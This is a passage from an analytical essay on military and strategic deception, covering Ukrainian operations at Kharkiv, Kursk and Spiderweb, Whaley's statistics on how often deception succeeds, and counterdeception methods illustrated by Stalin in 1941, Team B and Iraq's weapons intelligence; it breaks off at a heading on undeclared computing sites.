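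The secrecy that made this possible also damaged the Russian attack. According to the same study, even some senior officers of the General Staff learned of the plan only days beforehand, and tactical units received their orders within hours of crossing the border. They had little time to plan routes, arrange supplies or prepare for a fight. Because the uninformed units had to capture Kyiv, their ignorance did more harm than that of the Soviet troops who feigned an offensive in eastern Manchuria in 1945. Those troops had not known that the offensive was a sham, but they did not have to carry it out.

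Huminski thinks the American disclosures may have stopped Russia from staging a pretext for the invasion, since a provocation that the Americans had described in advance would have convinced few people in the West. He admits that this is hard to prove, and Russia may not have needed the pretext. The disclosures didn't prevent the invasion, but they helped the allies respond faster, at the risk of showing Russian counterintelligence where to look for leaks.

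### Kharkiv, September 2022

Ukraine talked openly throughout the summer of 2022 about retaking Kherson, in the south. Russia sent troops south, and Ukraine attacked there at the end of August. About a week later, Ukraine attacked in the northeastern Kharkiv region, where the Russian line was thin. Modern War Institute's *The Kherson Ruse* describes how local breakthroughs grew into encirclements and Russian soldiers reportedly fled on foot and by bicycle. Zelensky said on 12 September that Ukraine had retaken more than 6,000 square kilometres in the east and south since the start of the month.

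The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, says that deception was fundamental to this victory. Ukraine had hidden the place and strength of its second attack, while the first drew Russian attention for weeks. But "ruse" may be too strong a word for Kherson, because the southern offensive was real and Ukraine recaptured the city in November. It worked on the Russians much as the Soviet tank armies opposite Lvov had worked on the Germans in 1944. Drones cannot expose a real threat as fake, however many are watching. Because the offensive was real, it is also difficult to tell how much of the publicity Ukraine intended as deception.

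### Kursk, August 2024

After Kharkiv, surprise became rarer. In August 2024 the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group that follows the fighting daily, wrote that both sides had struggled to achieve operational surprise for a year and a half, as quoted by Business Insider. Ukrainian forces crossed into Russia's Kursk region on 6 August. Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's Kursk offensive proves surprise is still possible in modern war* calls the surprise "almost total". Lowy Institute's *The Battle of Kursk 2024* (2024), published within days, describes the advance as probably the largest by either side since late 2022.

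Ukraine hid the purpose of its troops better than their presence before the Kursk operation. In *How Ukraine Overcame the Transparent Battlefield to Achieve Operational Surprise in Kursk*, a US Army analysis, Boyer and Becker (2024) explain that the planners chose a quiet sector with transport links to both Kursk and the Kharkiv front. A Russian analyst who saw troops gathering there could reasonably have concluded that they were going to defend Kharkiv. Interviews with Ukrainian soldiers indicate that most of the force learned of the operation only hours before it began, so Russian hackers and eavesdroppers had little to find.

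These troops were as ill-informed as the Russians had been in 2022, but their task was much smaller. The Institute for the Study of War estimates that the force was roughly the size of a division.

The Russians may also have had more warning than their response suggested. In September 2024 The Guardian reported on documents that Ukraine said it had captured in Kursk, in which Russian officers had been anticipating an incursion for months. The newspaper couldn't verify them independently. If they are genuine, the Russians failed to act on a threat they had foreseen, so Ukrainian concealment would explain only part of the surprise. The surprise also brought Ukraine no lasting gain. Russia announced in April 2025 that it had recaptured the whole region. Ukraine denied this, but by then it had lost nearly all the ground it had taken.

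### Spiderweb, June 2025

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, used small drones to attack bases for Russia's long-range bombers, in an operation it called Spiderweb. One base was in eastern Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. The SBU had smuggled the drones into Russia and hidden them in wooden cabins on lorries. The roofs opened by remote control near the airfields, and the drones flew out.

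Zelensky said that Ukraine used 117 drones and prepared the operation for a little over eighteen months. If so, Ukraine kept this operation secret far longer than the others, perhaps because there was so little to see. Satellites could photograph the bombers in the open but could not distinguish these lorries from the thousands of others on Russian roads. In Whaley's terms, this was repackaging. The SBU hid the weapons, the method and the timing, though Russia almost certainly knew that Ukraine wanted to destroy its bombers.

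The damage remains disputed. The SBU claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials told Reuters that about 20 were hit and around 10 of those destroyed. Russia's defence ministry admitted only that several aircraft had caught fire. Satellite photographs confirmed that Ukraine had wrecked some bombers, so open surveillance was more useful for checking the result than for preventing the attack.

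### Decoys that need to be seen

More sensors make concealment harder, but they can make deceptive displays easier. *Deception In The 21st Century* points out that many American deceptions in the Pacific during the Second World War failed because Japan lacked the reconnaissance to notice them. An enemy with satellites and drones can hardly miss a display, but may also look more closely, so a dummy that fools a distant camera can fail when a drone hovers over it.

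Some decoys need to fool the enemy for only a few minutes. Throughout 2025, the Ukrainian air force counted imitation drones alongside armed ones in its reports on Russian raids. One common type, the Gerbera, is a cheap foam and plywood craft that can look like a larger attack drone on radar. Russia sends it to draw fire and use up missiles. Ukrainian officials say that some Gerberas carry small warheads, so a defender who identifies one still can't safely ignore it.

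In September 2025 about twenty Russian drones entered Poland, and NATO fighters shot several of them down. Much of the wreckage came from Gerberas. Polish officials called the incursion deliberate, while Russia said it had not planned to hit targets in Poland. Either way, the defenders could see the drones but had to send expensive aircraft against them before anyone could examine them on the ground.

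### How transparent is the battlefield?

The case for a "transparent battlefield" rests mainly on conditions at the front line, where drones watch continuously and an attacker who gathers vehicles is likely to lose them. Small Wars Journal (2025) reports that some analysts now consider large-scale manoeuvre impossible for this reason, and acknowledges that the long war of attrition seems to support them. It nevertheless agrees with critics such as Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, and Peter Singer, who accept that tactical visibility has improved but doubt that any "unblinking eye" will detect all human activities and intentions. The Lowy Institute similarly argues that seeing more of the battlefield does not necessarily mean understanding it.

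Critics cite Kursk most often, but they disagree about how much it proves. The Institute for the Study of War treats it as evidence that surprise is still possible on a "partially transparent" battlefield. Franz-Stefan Gady, a military analyst, made a narrower claim to Business Insider, that an army can still achieve surprise at the tactical level. Gady's claim seems safer, because one division crossing a weakly held border is a small operation compared with Uranus, for which the Soviets assembled about a million men. Neither side has hidden a force close to that size since 2022. Successes are also easier to study than failures, since an attack that drones detect and break up in its assembly area may never get a name.

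The critics have a stronger case about intent. Russia's preparations in 2022 were enormous and in plain view, yet several governments with access to the photographs did not expect the attack. More images of the tanks would probably not have changed their minds, because they already accepted that the tanks were there.

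## How often deception succeeded

Stalingrad, Kharkiv and Kursk show that deception can help an attacker, but they don't show how often it does. Historians have studied these cases largely because the attacker surprised the defender. Estimating a success rate requires a large set of operations, including some where deception failed and some where nobody tried it.

Whaley's *Stratagem* (1969) seems to have been the first such collection, published more than ten years before his theory of hiding and showing. It drew on official histories, memoirs and other published accounts of sixteen wars between 1914 and 1968. Whaley concluded that the deceiver is "almost always successful regardless of the sophistication of his victim".

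### The 168 operations

Whaley tried to include every case he could find of strategic surprise or strategic deception at the start of a war, campaign or major battle, and found 68. He added 47 examples of tactical surprise or deception and 53 operations that he knew had involved neither, for a total of 168. Almost all were large, and only two had an initial attacking force of fewer than about 5,000 men.

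For each operation, he decided whether one side had used deception and whether the attack had surprised the victim. He defined deception as an act intended to mislead, even if it misled nobody, and surprise as the victim's failure to predict the attack.

He gives separate counts for strategic and tactical operations. Most of his tables leave out the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, which he added late. Combining his counts for the other 167 operations gives this table:

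| | Surprise | No surprise | Total | Rate of surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 74 | 10 | 84 | 88% |
| No deception | 30 | 53 | 83 | 36% |

Each rate is the number of surprises in a row divided by the row's total. Surprise followed in 74 of the 84 operations with deception and 30 of the 83 without it. It was therefore about 2.4 times as common with deception, a difference of 52 percentage points. Chance probably doesn't explain a gap that large in 167 cases.

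The comparison is uneven, though, because a strategic operation could enter the list only if it involved surprise or deception. *Tactical Military Deception* (Van Vleet 1985), a US Army officer's thesis that reanalyses the same data, classes all 53 operations with neither surprise nor deception as tactical. Comparing only tactical operations is fairer. Surprise followed in 25 of the 28 that used deception (89 percent) and in 19 of the 72 that did not (26 percent). Strategic deceptions led to surprise at almost the same rate, in 49 of 56 cases, but there is no suitable group to compare them with.

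Two of the ten deceptions without surprise still worked. Both concern Germany's plan to invade Britain in 1940. After Hitler dropped the plan, the Germans kept up the threat as a hoax, and the British believed it for more than a year. There was no surprise because no invasion came. In another table Whaley counts both cases as successes, which raises deception's success rate to 76 of 84, or 90 percent.

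### Casualties and results

Whaley also compared casualties, including prisoners, in the 138 operations for which he had figures from both sides. In the 87 with surprise, the victim lost on average 14.5 men for each man the attacker lost. In the 51 without surprise, the figure was 1.7. A few mass surrenders account for much of this difference, so he removed the most extreme cases at both ends and divided the rest by whether the attacker had used deception:

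| | Operations | Victim's losses for each attacker lost |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise with deception | 59 | 6.3 |
| Surprise without deception | 20 | 2.0 |
| Deception without surprise | 5 | 1.3 |
| Neither | 40 | 1.1 |

These rows add up to 124, although he prints a total of 122, but the difference is too small to matter. His method of averaging matters more. He calculated the ratio for each battle and then averaged the ratios. Suppose that in one battle the victim loses ten men for every one the attacker loses, and in another the attacker loses ten for every one the victim loses. The ratios are 10 and 0.1, which average about 5, so the attacker seems to have a large advantage even though the two results are opposites. Removing the extremes reduces this distortion but doesn't eliminate it.

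When deception failed, as it did in five cases, the attackers' losses relative to the enemy's were no higher than in attacks without deception or surprise. This fits Daniel and Herbig's view that a deceiver loses little by trying, but five cases are very weak evidence.

It is harder to tell whether deception helped attackers reach their objectives. Whaley graded the results of 148 attacks. Of the 92 that achieved surprise, 63 went as planned or better, compared with 10 of the 56 that did not achieve it. He left out two extreme cases, the British landing at Tanga in East Africa in 1914 and the American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba in 1961. Both failed despite surprise, but adding them would only change the first figure to 63 of 94.

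These figures compare attacks with and without surprise, whatever caused the surprise. He graded the results of attacks with and without deception only for landings from the sea. Of the 28 landings with deception, 17 went as planned or better and 6 ended in defeat. Of the 5 without it, 1 went as planned or better and 1 ended in defeat. He thought deception explained why landings from the sea fail less often than their critics predict. However, the defeat rates are nearly equal, at 21 and 20 percent, and five landings are too few for a useful comparison.

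### A larger database

Around 1980 the CIA-sponsored Deception Research Program used a larger historical database, which recorded more than fifty attributes for each of 232 engagements between 1914 and 1973.

The programme's best-known result concerns Magruder's principle, which holds that reinforcing a belief is easier than changing one. In 110 of 131 deceptions, or 84 percent, the plan matched what the victim already believed, and surprise was more likely in those cases. The 84 percent is the share of plans that matched a preconception, not the share that succeeded. The researchers also had to work out afterwards what each victim had believed, which is often uncertain.

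Recording more attributes allows finer comparisons, but it also produces more accidental patterns. Fifty attributes form 1,225 pairs. Even if none were related, a test that gives a false alarm one time in twenty would pick out about sixty pairs. The 1969 data probably contain one such accident. Of the 14 attacks that began on a Friday, 12 achieved surprise, compared with 12 of the 25 that began on a Sunday. The Friday rate, 86 percent, is almost as high as the rate for deception. Whaley admitted that he had no explanation, and there may not be one. The result for deception rests on many more cases, so the main doubt about it is how the cases got onto the list.

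### Missing cases

About halfway through his research, Whaley made it a rule to look closely for deception whenever a source reported surprise. The rule helps a researcher find deceptions, but it is a bad way to measure how often they succeed, because searching hardest where the victim was surprised turns up a larger share of the deceptions that worked than of those that failed.

Failed deceptions are harder to find than successful ones. If a defender never noticed a dummy camp, or noticed it and took no action, he may have left no record of it. The attacker has little reason to describe the failure in his memoirs. Historians may then describe the battle as an ordinary assault.

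If 27 of the 53 operations recorded as having neither surprise nor deception had in fact included a failed deception, the rate of surprise would be 67 percent with deception (74 of 111) and 54 percent without it (30 of 56). The gap would shrink from 52 percentage points to 13. With 35 such cases, it would disappear. That many mistakes seem unlikely, because Whaley describes these operations as explicitly known to have involved no deception, but it is hard to be sure that a staff never tried to mislead anyone.

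Other gaps in the list make deception look less effective than it was. Some of the 30 surprises without deception may have involved undiscovered tricks, especially as Whaley finished shortly before the British and American governments began to open their secret files on wartime deception. He also warns that his list grossly under-represents operations with neither surprise nor deception. If it had ten times as many, the share of operations without deception that achieved surprise would fall from 36 percent to about 5 percent. The errors bias the estimate in different directions, so correcting only one could make it worse.

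Knowing the outcome can also influence how a researcher classifies a case. Whaley says that he analysed past operations as if they were still under way, but he knew how they had ended, and only six were already labelled as deceptions when he found them. In his introduction to the 2007 reprint, he lists very unequal casualties and results far from what people expected as clues to surprise or deception. If he used these clues in the 1960s, his casualty comparison is partly circular, because he would have been more likely to classify lopsided battles as surprises.

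Attackers who deceive may also have other advantages, though greater numbers don't seem to be the main one. For attacks after the First World War, the ratios of attackers to defenders in Whaley's tables average about 1.2 to 1 with surprise and 1.1 to 1 without it. The difference was larger in the First World War, when the averages were about 2.5 to 1 with surprise and 1.8 to 1 without it.

Better preparation is harder to rule out as a cause of surprise. Of the surprise attacks with a known starting hour, 49 of 93 began between ten at night and six in the morning, compared with 9 of 38 attacks without surprise. An army that can attack in the dark has probably trained well, and its staff may also have had time to plan a deception. Some of the surprise that followed deception may therefore have come from darkness, training or secrecy.

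Later writers have sometimes dropped these cautions. *Surprise and Deception in the Early War Years, 1940-1942* (Reuss 1993), a US Army War College paper, reports that deception improved the outcome and saved lives in most of the 168 cases. Whaley found deception in only 85 of them, counting Czechoslovakia, and it didn't always produce surprise, so the claim can only be right if it refers to those 85 cases.

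Van Vleet made a more careful attempt to extend the work. He added comparisons of force ratios, territory gained and the number of tricks used, and tried several ways of weighting the results. This can show whether a pattern depends on the scoring method, but it isn't an independent test of how often deception works, because he used the same battles with the same omissions.

A better test would draw operations at random from a complete list. One group of researchers would look for deception in the attackers' plans without knowing the outcome, and another would judge from the defenders' records whether they had been misled. This would be slow work, and armies don't always keep their plans. Whaley suggested an easier test using matched war games with and without deception. The organisers could decide which players used deception, so that better-prepared players would not use it more often.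 But a player in a game has less to lose than a commander and less time to notice that something is wrong.

### Four meanings of success

A success rate also depends on what counts as success. There are at least four possibilities:

- The activity stays unseen. The observer doesn't notice the troops, weapons or building work at all.
- The observer sees the activity but misreads its purpose, as when he takes preparations for an attack for an exercise.
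- The observer responds late. He may have suspected the truth all along but waited for better evidence.
- The deceiver achieves his objective, such as capturing a city or completing a weapon.

Anadyr, the Soviet deployment to Cuba, could be coded as either a success or a failure, depending on the measure used. It mostly failed to hide the activity, since the Americans were tracking the ships in early August, although they did not see the nuclear warheads. It did mislead them about its purpose, and in their September estimate they judged ballistic missiles unlikely. It also delayed their response until about five weeks after the first missiles landed. But it did not achieve its objective of presenting Kennedy with a finished base.

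The 1969 tables list the Bay of Pigs landing as a deception that led to surprise, although Castro's forces defeated the invaders within three days. By contrast, the Germans who feigned an invasion of Britain after 1940 wanted the British to see their preparations, so it would make no sense to judge them by whether their activity stayed hidden.

A deception can delay a response without convincing anyone. Van Vleet illustrates this with an imaginary duel in which whoever fires the first killing shot wins. One duelist sets up a dummy that looks exactly like himself, so his opponent has only an even chance of picking the right target. The opponent can wait until he is close enough to tell them apart, but the first duelist may shoot him before then. He may lose because of the dummy even though he never believes it is real. Crimea in 2014 was similar, since Ukraine's leaders knew that the soldiers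 were Russian but not what they would do next.

The overall success rate, like the verdict on single cases, depends on how success is measured. Whaley wrote detailed accounts of 115 operations and found some more or less specific warning in every one, so none succeeded if success means keeping the victim completely unwarned. If it means achieving surprise, deception succeeded in 74 of 84 cases. If it means reaching the objective, the closest figure is that 63 of 92 surprise attacks went as planned or better, though some of those involved no deception. Whaley did not tabulate how long victims delayed their response.

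Surprise can be partial. Whaley distinguishes surprise about whether an attack will come from surprise about its time, place, strength and style. Before Operation Bagration, the Germans expected a Soviet offensive in the summer of 1944 but were wrong about where the main blow would fall. Recording surprise only as yes or no puts this case in the same category as an attack nobody had thought possible.

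### Battles and treaty evasion

There are several reasons not to treat the 88 percent as the chance that a state could hide a forbidden programme from treaty inspectors.

A deception before a battle usually has to last for weeks, while a forbidden programme may have to stay hidden for years. If a deception has an 88 percent chance of surviving each month, independent of the other months, it has about a 22 percent chance of lasting a year (0.88¹²) and a less than 0.1 percent chance of lasting five years.

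These figures are no more reliable as a forecast than the original 88 percent. Biopreparat kept its civilian cover for more than a decade, so the months were clearly not independent. An observer who accepted a cover story last month will probably accept it this month unless a defector or a new sensor gives him a reason to reconsider. The calculation shows only that a rate for short deceptions can't be applied to long ones without information about how the risk of exposure changes over time.

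Observers also have different choices in peacetime. A general who expects an attack must decide within days where to send his reserves, and he can't inspect the enemy's camp. A treaty partner can usually wait, ask for an explanation and compare it with what he sees next year, and he may have a right to visit. But a general at war already knows that he has an enemy. The treaty partner has to decide whether there is a violation, and he may hesitate to accuse a state that could be innocent.

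The consequences of discovery also differ for the deceiver. An army that loses surprise can sometimes still win by force. A state caught building a forbidden facility may have to stop, although it can also refuse, bargain or build elsewhere.

When an attack begins, the defender learns where the enemy really was, and historians can later compare that with what the defender had expected. A successful treaty evasion, however, may never come to light. The best evasions would then be missing from every list, as would any failed attempts that a government discovered and settled in private. Nobody can calculate a success rate for treaty evasion from the exposed cases alone, because the total number of attempts is unknown.

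## Detecting deception without seeing it everywhere

Nobody knows how many treaty evasions have succeeded, but observers still have to judge each case. They can err by accepting a false picture or by rejecting a true one because they suspect a trick, as the Germans did in June 1944 when they dismissed the real build-up in Belorussia. A counterdeception method should therefore be able to identify honest parties as well as dishonest ones.

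### Comparing explanations

Analysts usually begin by listing all the reasonable explanations for the evidence, including an innocent one, and asking what they would expect to see if each were true. A piece of evidence helps only if it is more likely under one explanation than under another.

Before the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, most American intelligence agencies thought Iraq was buying high-strength aluminium tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Iraq said the tubes were for rockets. Investigators who searched the country after the invasion found that rockets best explained the purchases. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a 2005 report for President George W. Bush on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, describes what the agencies knew beforehand. Three of the facts compare roughly like this:

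| Fact | If the tubes were for centrifuges | If they were for rockets |
|---|---|---|
| The tubes could work in a centrifuge | Certain | Possible |
| They had the same dimensions and material as tubes in rockets Iraq had declared in 1996 | An odd coincidence | Expected |
| Iraq said they were for rockets | Expected, as a cover story | Expected, as the truth |

The first fact slightly favours centrifuges, and the second strongly favours rockets. Iraq's statement favours neither, because Iraq would have said the same thing either way. American analysts called the statement a "cover story", and it could have been one, but that was no reason to become more confident about centrifuges.

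### Checking sources and channels

An analyst also needs to know how each report reached him and who could have tampered with it. Almost everything the Americans believed about Iraq's mobile biological weapons plants came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The Pentagon's human intelligence service passed on his reports but took no responsibility for checking him, arguing that its officers were merely "conduits" and that analysts should judge his credibility. Some CIA officers found reasons to doubt him, but their superiors never told policymakers.

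Counting reports instead of sources makes this problem worse. The WMD Commission noted that frequent short articles in the President's daily intelligence summary could seem to confirm each other even when they all came from the same source. Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the UN Security Council included information from another source, whom the agencies had officially discredited almost a year earlier. The agencies had no uniform rule for recalling reports that turned out to be false, so some readers may never have learned that he had been discredited.

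If two independent channels conflict, at least one is wrong or misunderstood, and the conflict is a good place to look for deception. Satellite photographs from 2001 contradicted Curveball's account of the mobile plants. Analysts decided that Iraq had hidden the plants from the satellites. They should also have considered that Curveball might be lying, which would have taken much less effort than hiding a network of weapons plants.

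Evidence that is hard or impossible to fake deserves more weight. In Sverdlovsk the KGB could confiscate hospital records, but it couldn't change the direction of the wind on 2 April 1979 or where the victims had been working. Evidence that is hard to fake can still mislead an observer about intentions, as the real Soviet tank armies opposite Lvov did in 1944.

### What a fruitless search is worth

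The hardest evidence to interpret is often a search that finds nothing. Its value depends on how likely the search was to find something that was there. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the exact relationship:

P(site, given that the search found nothing) = P(search finds nothing, given a site) × P(site) ÷ P(search finds nothing)

P means "probability of". P(site) is the probability that a hidden site exists before the search, called the prior.

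Suppose that inspectors search 1,000 regions and that 100 of them contain a hidden site, so the prior for any one region is 10 percent. The search finds 90 percent of the sites and never raises a false alarm. It will miss 10 sites, and it will also find nothing in the 900 regions that have none. Of the 910 fruitless searches, 10 took place in a region with a site, which is about 1.1 percent. Weaker searches give less reassurance:

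| Chance of finding a site that exists | Sites missed | All fruitless searches | Probability of a site after a fruitless search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 910 | 1.1% |
| 30% | 70 | 970 | 7.2% |
| 0% | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |

The last row describes a search that could never find a site, so it leaves the probability at 10 percent. Absher's colleagues mistook this kind of search for a good one in 1962, during the gap in U-2 flights over Cuba.

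The table also shows that a fruitless search never makes a hidden site more likely. A search without false alarms is certain to find nothing if there is no site and might find the site if there is one, so finding nothing is at least as likely without a site as with one. An analyst who thinks the other side is very good at hiding things can reasonably say that his search proved little, but he has no reason to become more suspicious.

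Several channels are better than one if they fail independently. Suppose satellites, radio intercepts and agents each have a 50 percent chance of missing a site. If their failures are independent, all three will miss it 12.5 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). But a single cover plan might defeat all three, for example by putting the site inside a working factory that explains the building, the communications and the staff. If this plan works half the time and the channels always succeed or fail together, all three will miss the site 50 percent of the time, and the second and third channels add nothing. If the prior probability of a site is 10 percent, finding nothing through all three channels lowers it to about 1.4 percent if they are independent, but only to about 5.3 percent if they fail together.

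Nobody knows these numbers exactly. The prior is a judgement, and so is the chance of finding a site, unless someone has tested the search on sites whose locations are already known. Writing the numbers down still helps two analysts who disagree see whether they differ about the other side's honesty or about the quality of the search.

### Heuer's method and the experiments

Heuer, the CIA veteran who studied how expectations mislead analysts, developed a simpler procedure that needs no probabilities, called analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). It appears in the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a collection of articles he wrote between 1978 and 1986. ACH has eight steps:

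1. List all the hypotheses.
2. List the important evidence.
3. Draw a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and judge how well each item fits each hypothesis.
4. Remove evidence that fits all of them about equally well.
5. Draw a tentative conclusion about how likely each hypothesis is, looking mainly at the evidence against it.
6. Check whether the conclusion depends on a few items that could be wrong.
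7. Report the conclusion.
8. List future events that would show whether it needs to change.

In one common version, analysts score how well each report fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent), and add up only the negative scores. Suppose hypothesis A fits four reports very well but strongly conflicts with a fifth, while hypothesis B has almost nothing to do with the first four and mildly conflicts with the fifth. A scores −2 and B scores −1, so B ranks higher even though hardly any evidence supports it.

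Ignoring favourable evidence makes some sense when deception is possible, because a deceiver designs his cover story to fit what the target will see. But a deceiver can also plant a report that conflicts with the truth. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) point out another problem in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, which is that ACH can depart from Bayes' rule when some hypotheses start out much more likely than others. This probably applies to undeclared sites, since most buildings are not secret weapons plants.

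The experiments don't support Heuer's claim, in his chapter on Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), that the method is a "surprisingly effective, proven process". Dhami and colleagues randomly assigned fifty intelligence analysts either to train in ACH and use it or to work however they liked. The analysts read about an imaginary region where four tribes made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 percent of the population. They learned how common each of twelve characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, was in each tribe, and which of these characteristics a detained man had. They then estimated the probability that he belonged to each tribe.

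On average, the analysts who used ACH missed the probabilities given by Bayes' rule by 26 percentage points, and the others missed them by 21. With only 25 people in each group, this difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that ACH helped. The four probabilities should have added up to 100 percent, but their sum averaged 177 percent with ACH and 154 percent without it. ACH did make analysts much better at recognising which characteristics were most useful for telling the tribes apart. But within the ACH group, the people best at this were hardly more accurate than the rest.

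Simple arithmetic helped more. Researchers adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100 percent, and the average error fell by 35 percent. Averaging the adjusted answers of all fifty analysts brought the total reduction to 61 percent. Averaging mostly evens out extreme answers, and it reduced the error of randomly generated answers by a similar amount. It also wouldn't correct a mistake all the analysts shared, such as trusting the same false report.

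The experiment has an important limitation as a test of counterdeception because the analysts were supposed to assume that the detained man had taken a truth serum. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, note that earlier evaluations also used evidence that participants could assume was perfectly accurate. They write that recent research casts doubt on whether ACH reduces bias or improves judgement. The method may work better against an opponent who lies, but its supporters would need to show this.

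There is also some reason to think ACH would work worse. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, point out that judging evidence one item at a time discourages analysts from considering how the items depend on each other. An analyst might enter five reports from a single source, such as Curveball, as five separate rows. ACH still leaves a written record that others can check, which is valuable on controversial questions. But an analyst who uses it should group the reports by source first and shouldn't treat the final scores as probabilities.

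### Stalin in 1941

An observer determined not to be fooled can do as badly as a gullible one. Before Germany invaded in June 1941, Stalin received reports of its preparations. Pirnie writes that Stalin thought Western powers had invented the reports to draw him into a war with Germany, and that this belief kept the Red Army from mobilising in time.

Stalin had good reason to be careful with a warning from London, since Britain was at war with Germany and would have benefited from Soviet help. But a British trick couldn't account for the German divisions on his border. He needed to find evidence about the divisions that didn't depend on the British and weigh the German explanation for them against the possibility of an attack.

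In 1941 Stalin trusted the false rumour that Hitler would issue an ultimatum before attacking. In spring 1942, expecting an attack on Moscow, he took the signs of the real German offensive in Ukraine for a feint. In both years he dismissed evidence against what he already believed as deception.

### Team B and the missing submarine detectors

In 1976 the director of central intelligence arranged for outside experts to examine the evidence behind the official estimates of Soviet nuclear forces. The group, known as Team B and led by the historian Richard Pipes, had twelve weeks to do the work. In *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), Team B acknowledged that the organisers had deliberately chosen people who took a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did.

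One chapter concerned American missile submarines, which were valuable because the Soviets apparently couldn't find them. The official 1975 estimate gave the Soviets little chance of detecting and tracking them in the open ocean within ten years. Team B objected that the Soviets had spent heavily on ways of finding submarines without listening for them, such as detecting their wakes or magnetic fields. Given this spending, it wrote, "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand". It suggested that the Soviets might already have some systems in service.

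The spending was evidence that the Soviets wanted such a system. The lack of a visible system was, if anything, evidence that they had not yet succeeded. They might have succeeded in secret, but a failed or unfinished programme would explain the lack of a visible system at least as well. Team B reasoned as though failing to find a system made a hidden one more likely.

It also made a more modest and fair claim, that the agencies knew too little about Soviet research to rule out success over ten years. The blog GeoGarage (2017) describes SOKS, a wake detector that the Soviets fitted to attack submarines, and quotes a 1974 American intelligence assessment that such methods were unlikely to work at long range. Both accounts could be right, since a device that helps one submarine follow another may be no use for searching an ocean.

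Intelligence officials gave Team B a mixed review in a CIA draft, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (February 1977). They wrote that its alternative view was "asserted, not documented", but thought its main complaint was "close to the mark" because the agencies had made too little effort to understand Soviet thinking. For example, official estimates had assumed that Soviet leaders would be satisfied with enough missiles to guarantee retaliation. According to the draft, the Soviets had rejected that policy in the mid-1960s. On submarine detection, however, the reviewers thought the official estimators had based their conclusion on analysis of the evidence, not on an assumption that the Soviets thought like Americans.

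Team B was useful because it challenged a shared assumption, but its members could be expected to argue only that the Soviet threat was larger than the agencies believed. The WMD Commission later cited this as a flaw in the exercise and recommended that groups set up to contradict the agencies sometimes argue that a threat is smaller than it seems.

### Iraq in 2003

The agencies had good reasons to suspect Iraq. It had used chemical weapons, it had hidden much of its nuclear programme before 1991, and it had never accounted for some of the stocks it had declared. In October 2002 the agencies jointly estimated that Iraq had biological weapons, probably had chemical weapons (perhaps as much as 500 tons), and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, investigators found no biological stockpiles, no substantial chemical stockpiles and no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The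 commission, led by former senator Charles Robb and Judge Laurence Silberman, told Bush that the agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgments, according to the Arms Control Association.

The WMD Commission blamed analysts for turning a reasonable hypothesis, that Iraq still had banned weapons, into a presumption that almost nothing could disprove. Because Iraq had deceived them before, they took their failure to find weapons as a sign that it was deceiving them again. The CIA's nuclear analysts said that only a very well-placed and reliable human source could have persuaded them that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme. Several human sources did say that Iraq had no banned weapons, but intelligence officers tended to treat such reports as disinformation.

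One of these sources explained that Iraq would never admit to having no such weapons, because doing so would be tantamount to suicide in the Middle East. Investigators later reached a similar conclusion. Saddam Hussein had destroyed his stocks after the 1991 war because he wanted the UN to lift its sanctions, but he kept obstructing inspectors and causing confusion because he also wanted to look strong. The analysts were right that Iraq was being secretive, but they didn't seriously consider that Saddam might be hiding weakness, as the Soviets had done with their bombers in the 1950s.

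Mistakes about one programme also spread to others. A senior analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq had few chemical weapons. Curveball's invented stories about a biological weapons programme changed their minds, because they reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too.

The agencies also misread their own photographs. They estimated that Iraq had added much of its chemical stockpile in the previous year, mainly because satellites had seen what looked like chemical munitions moving through ammunition depots. The United States had more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites between 2001 and 2002, but the analysts didn't know how much it had grown. Some of the apparent increase in activity may have come from taking more pictures. After the war, imagery specialists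 concluded that the movements had probably been ordinary maintenance and supply work.

The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments. The Nation's *WMD Commission Stonewalls* complains that the commission ignored whether Bush and his officials had overstated the intelligence they received. The commission's charter did not cover that question, so its report is a better guide to the analysts' mistakes than to the decision to go to war.

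### When suspicion is reasonable

Even after Iraq, analysts have good reason to suspect known deceivers. Iraq had a real record of deception, which by the early 1990s included feeding false information to American intelligence. Only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew about some of his decisions to destroy weapons and stop work. The commission doubted that even more imaginative analysis would have led the agencies to the right answer, but thought they could have been "less wrong" and more open about how little they knew.

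A state's past deception is a good reason to think it more likely to be hiding something now. An inspector who knows the state has cheated before might put the chance of a hidden site at 40 percent. If he finds nothing in a search that would detect such a site 90 percent of the time, the chance falls to about 6 percent. If the search would detect it only 30 percent of the time, the chance falls to about 32 percent. The more suspicious he is at the start, the more searching he should need before he is satisfied, but a good search that finds nothing should still reassure him.

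Visible attempts to hide something can also raise the probability of a violation, unlike a search that finds nothing. How much depends on how often innocent states hide things in the same way. The American silo shelters of the 1970s, for example, may only have kept out the weather. An inspector who sees a new cover therefore has good reason to ask for its removal, but much less reason to claim to know what is underneath.

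He may also decide to keep searching when a violation is unlikely, because missing one would be very dangerous. A 7 percent chance of a secret weapons plant could easily justify another inspection, but it wouldn't justify reporting that the plant exists. Analysts can lose sight of this difference when the stakes are high. The 2002 estimate leaned towards the worst case because American troops might soon face whatever weapons Iraq had. That was a sensible way to prepare the troops, but the estimate didn't disclose it. When the CIA's counterterrorism analysts wrote a similarly aggressive paper on possible links between Iraq and al-Qaeda, they stated their approach in the paper.

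## Finding undeclared computing sites

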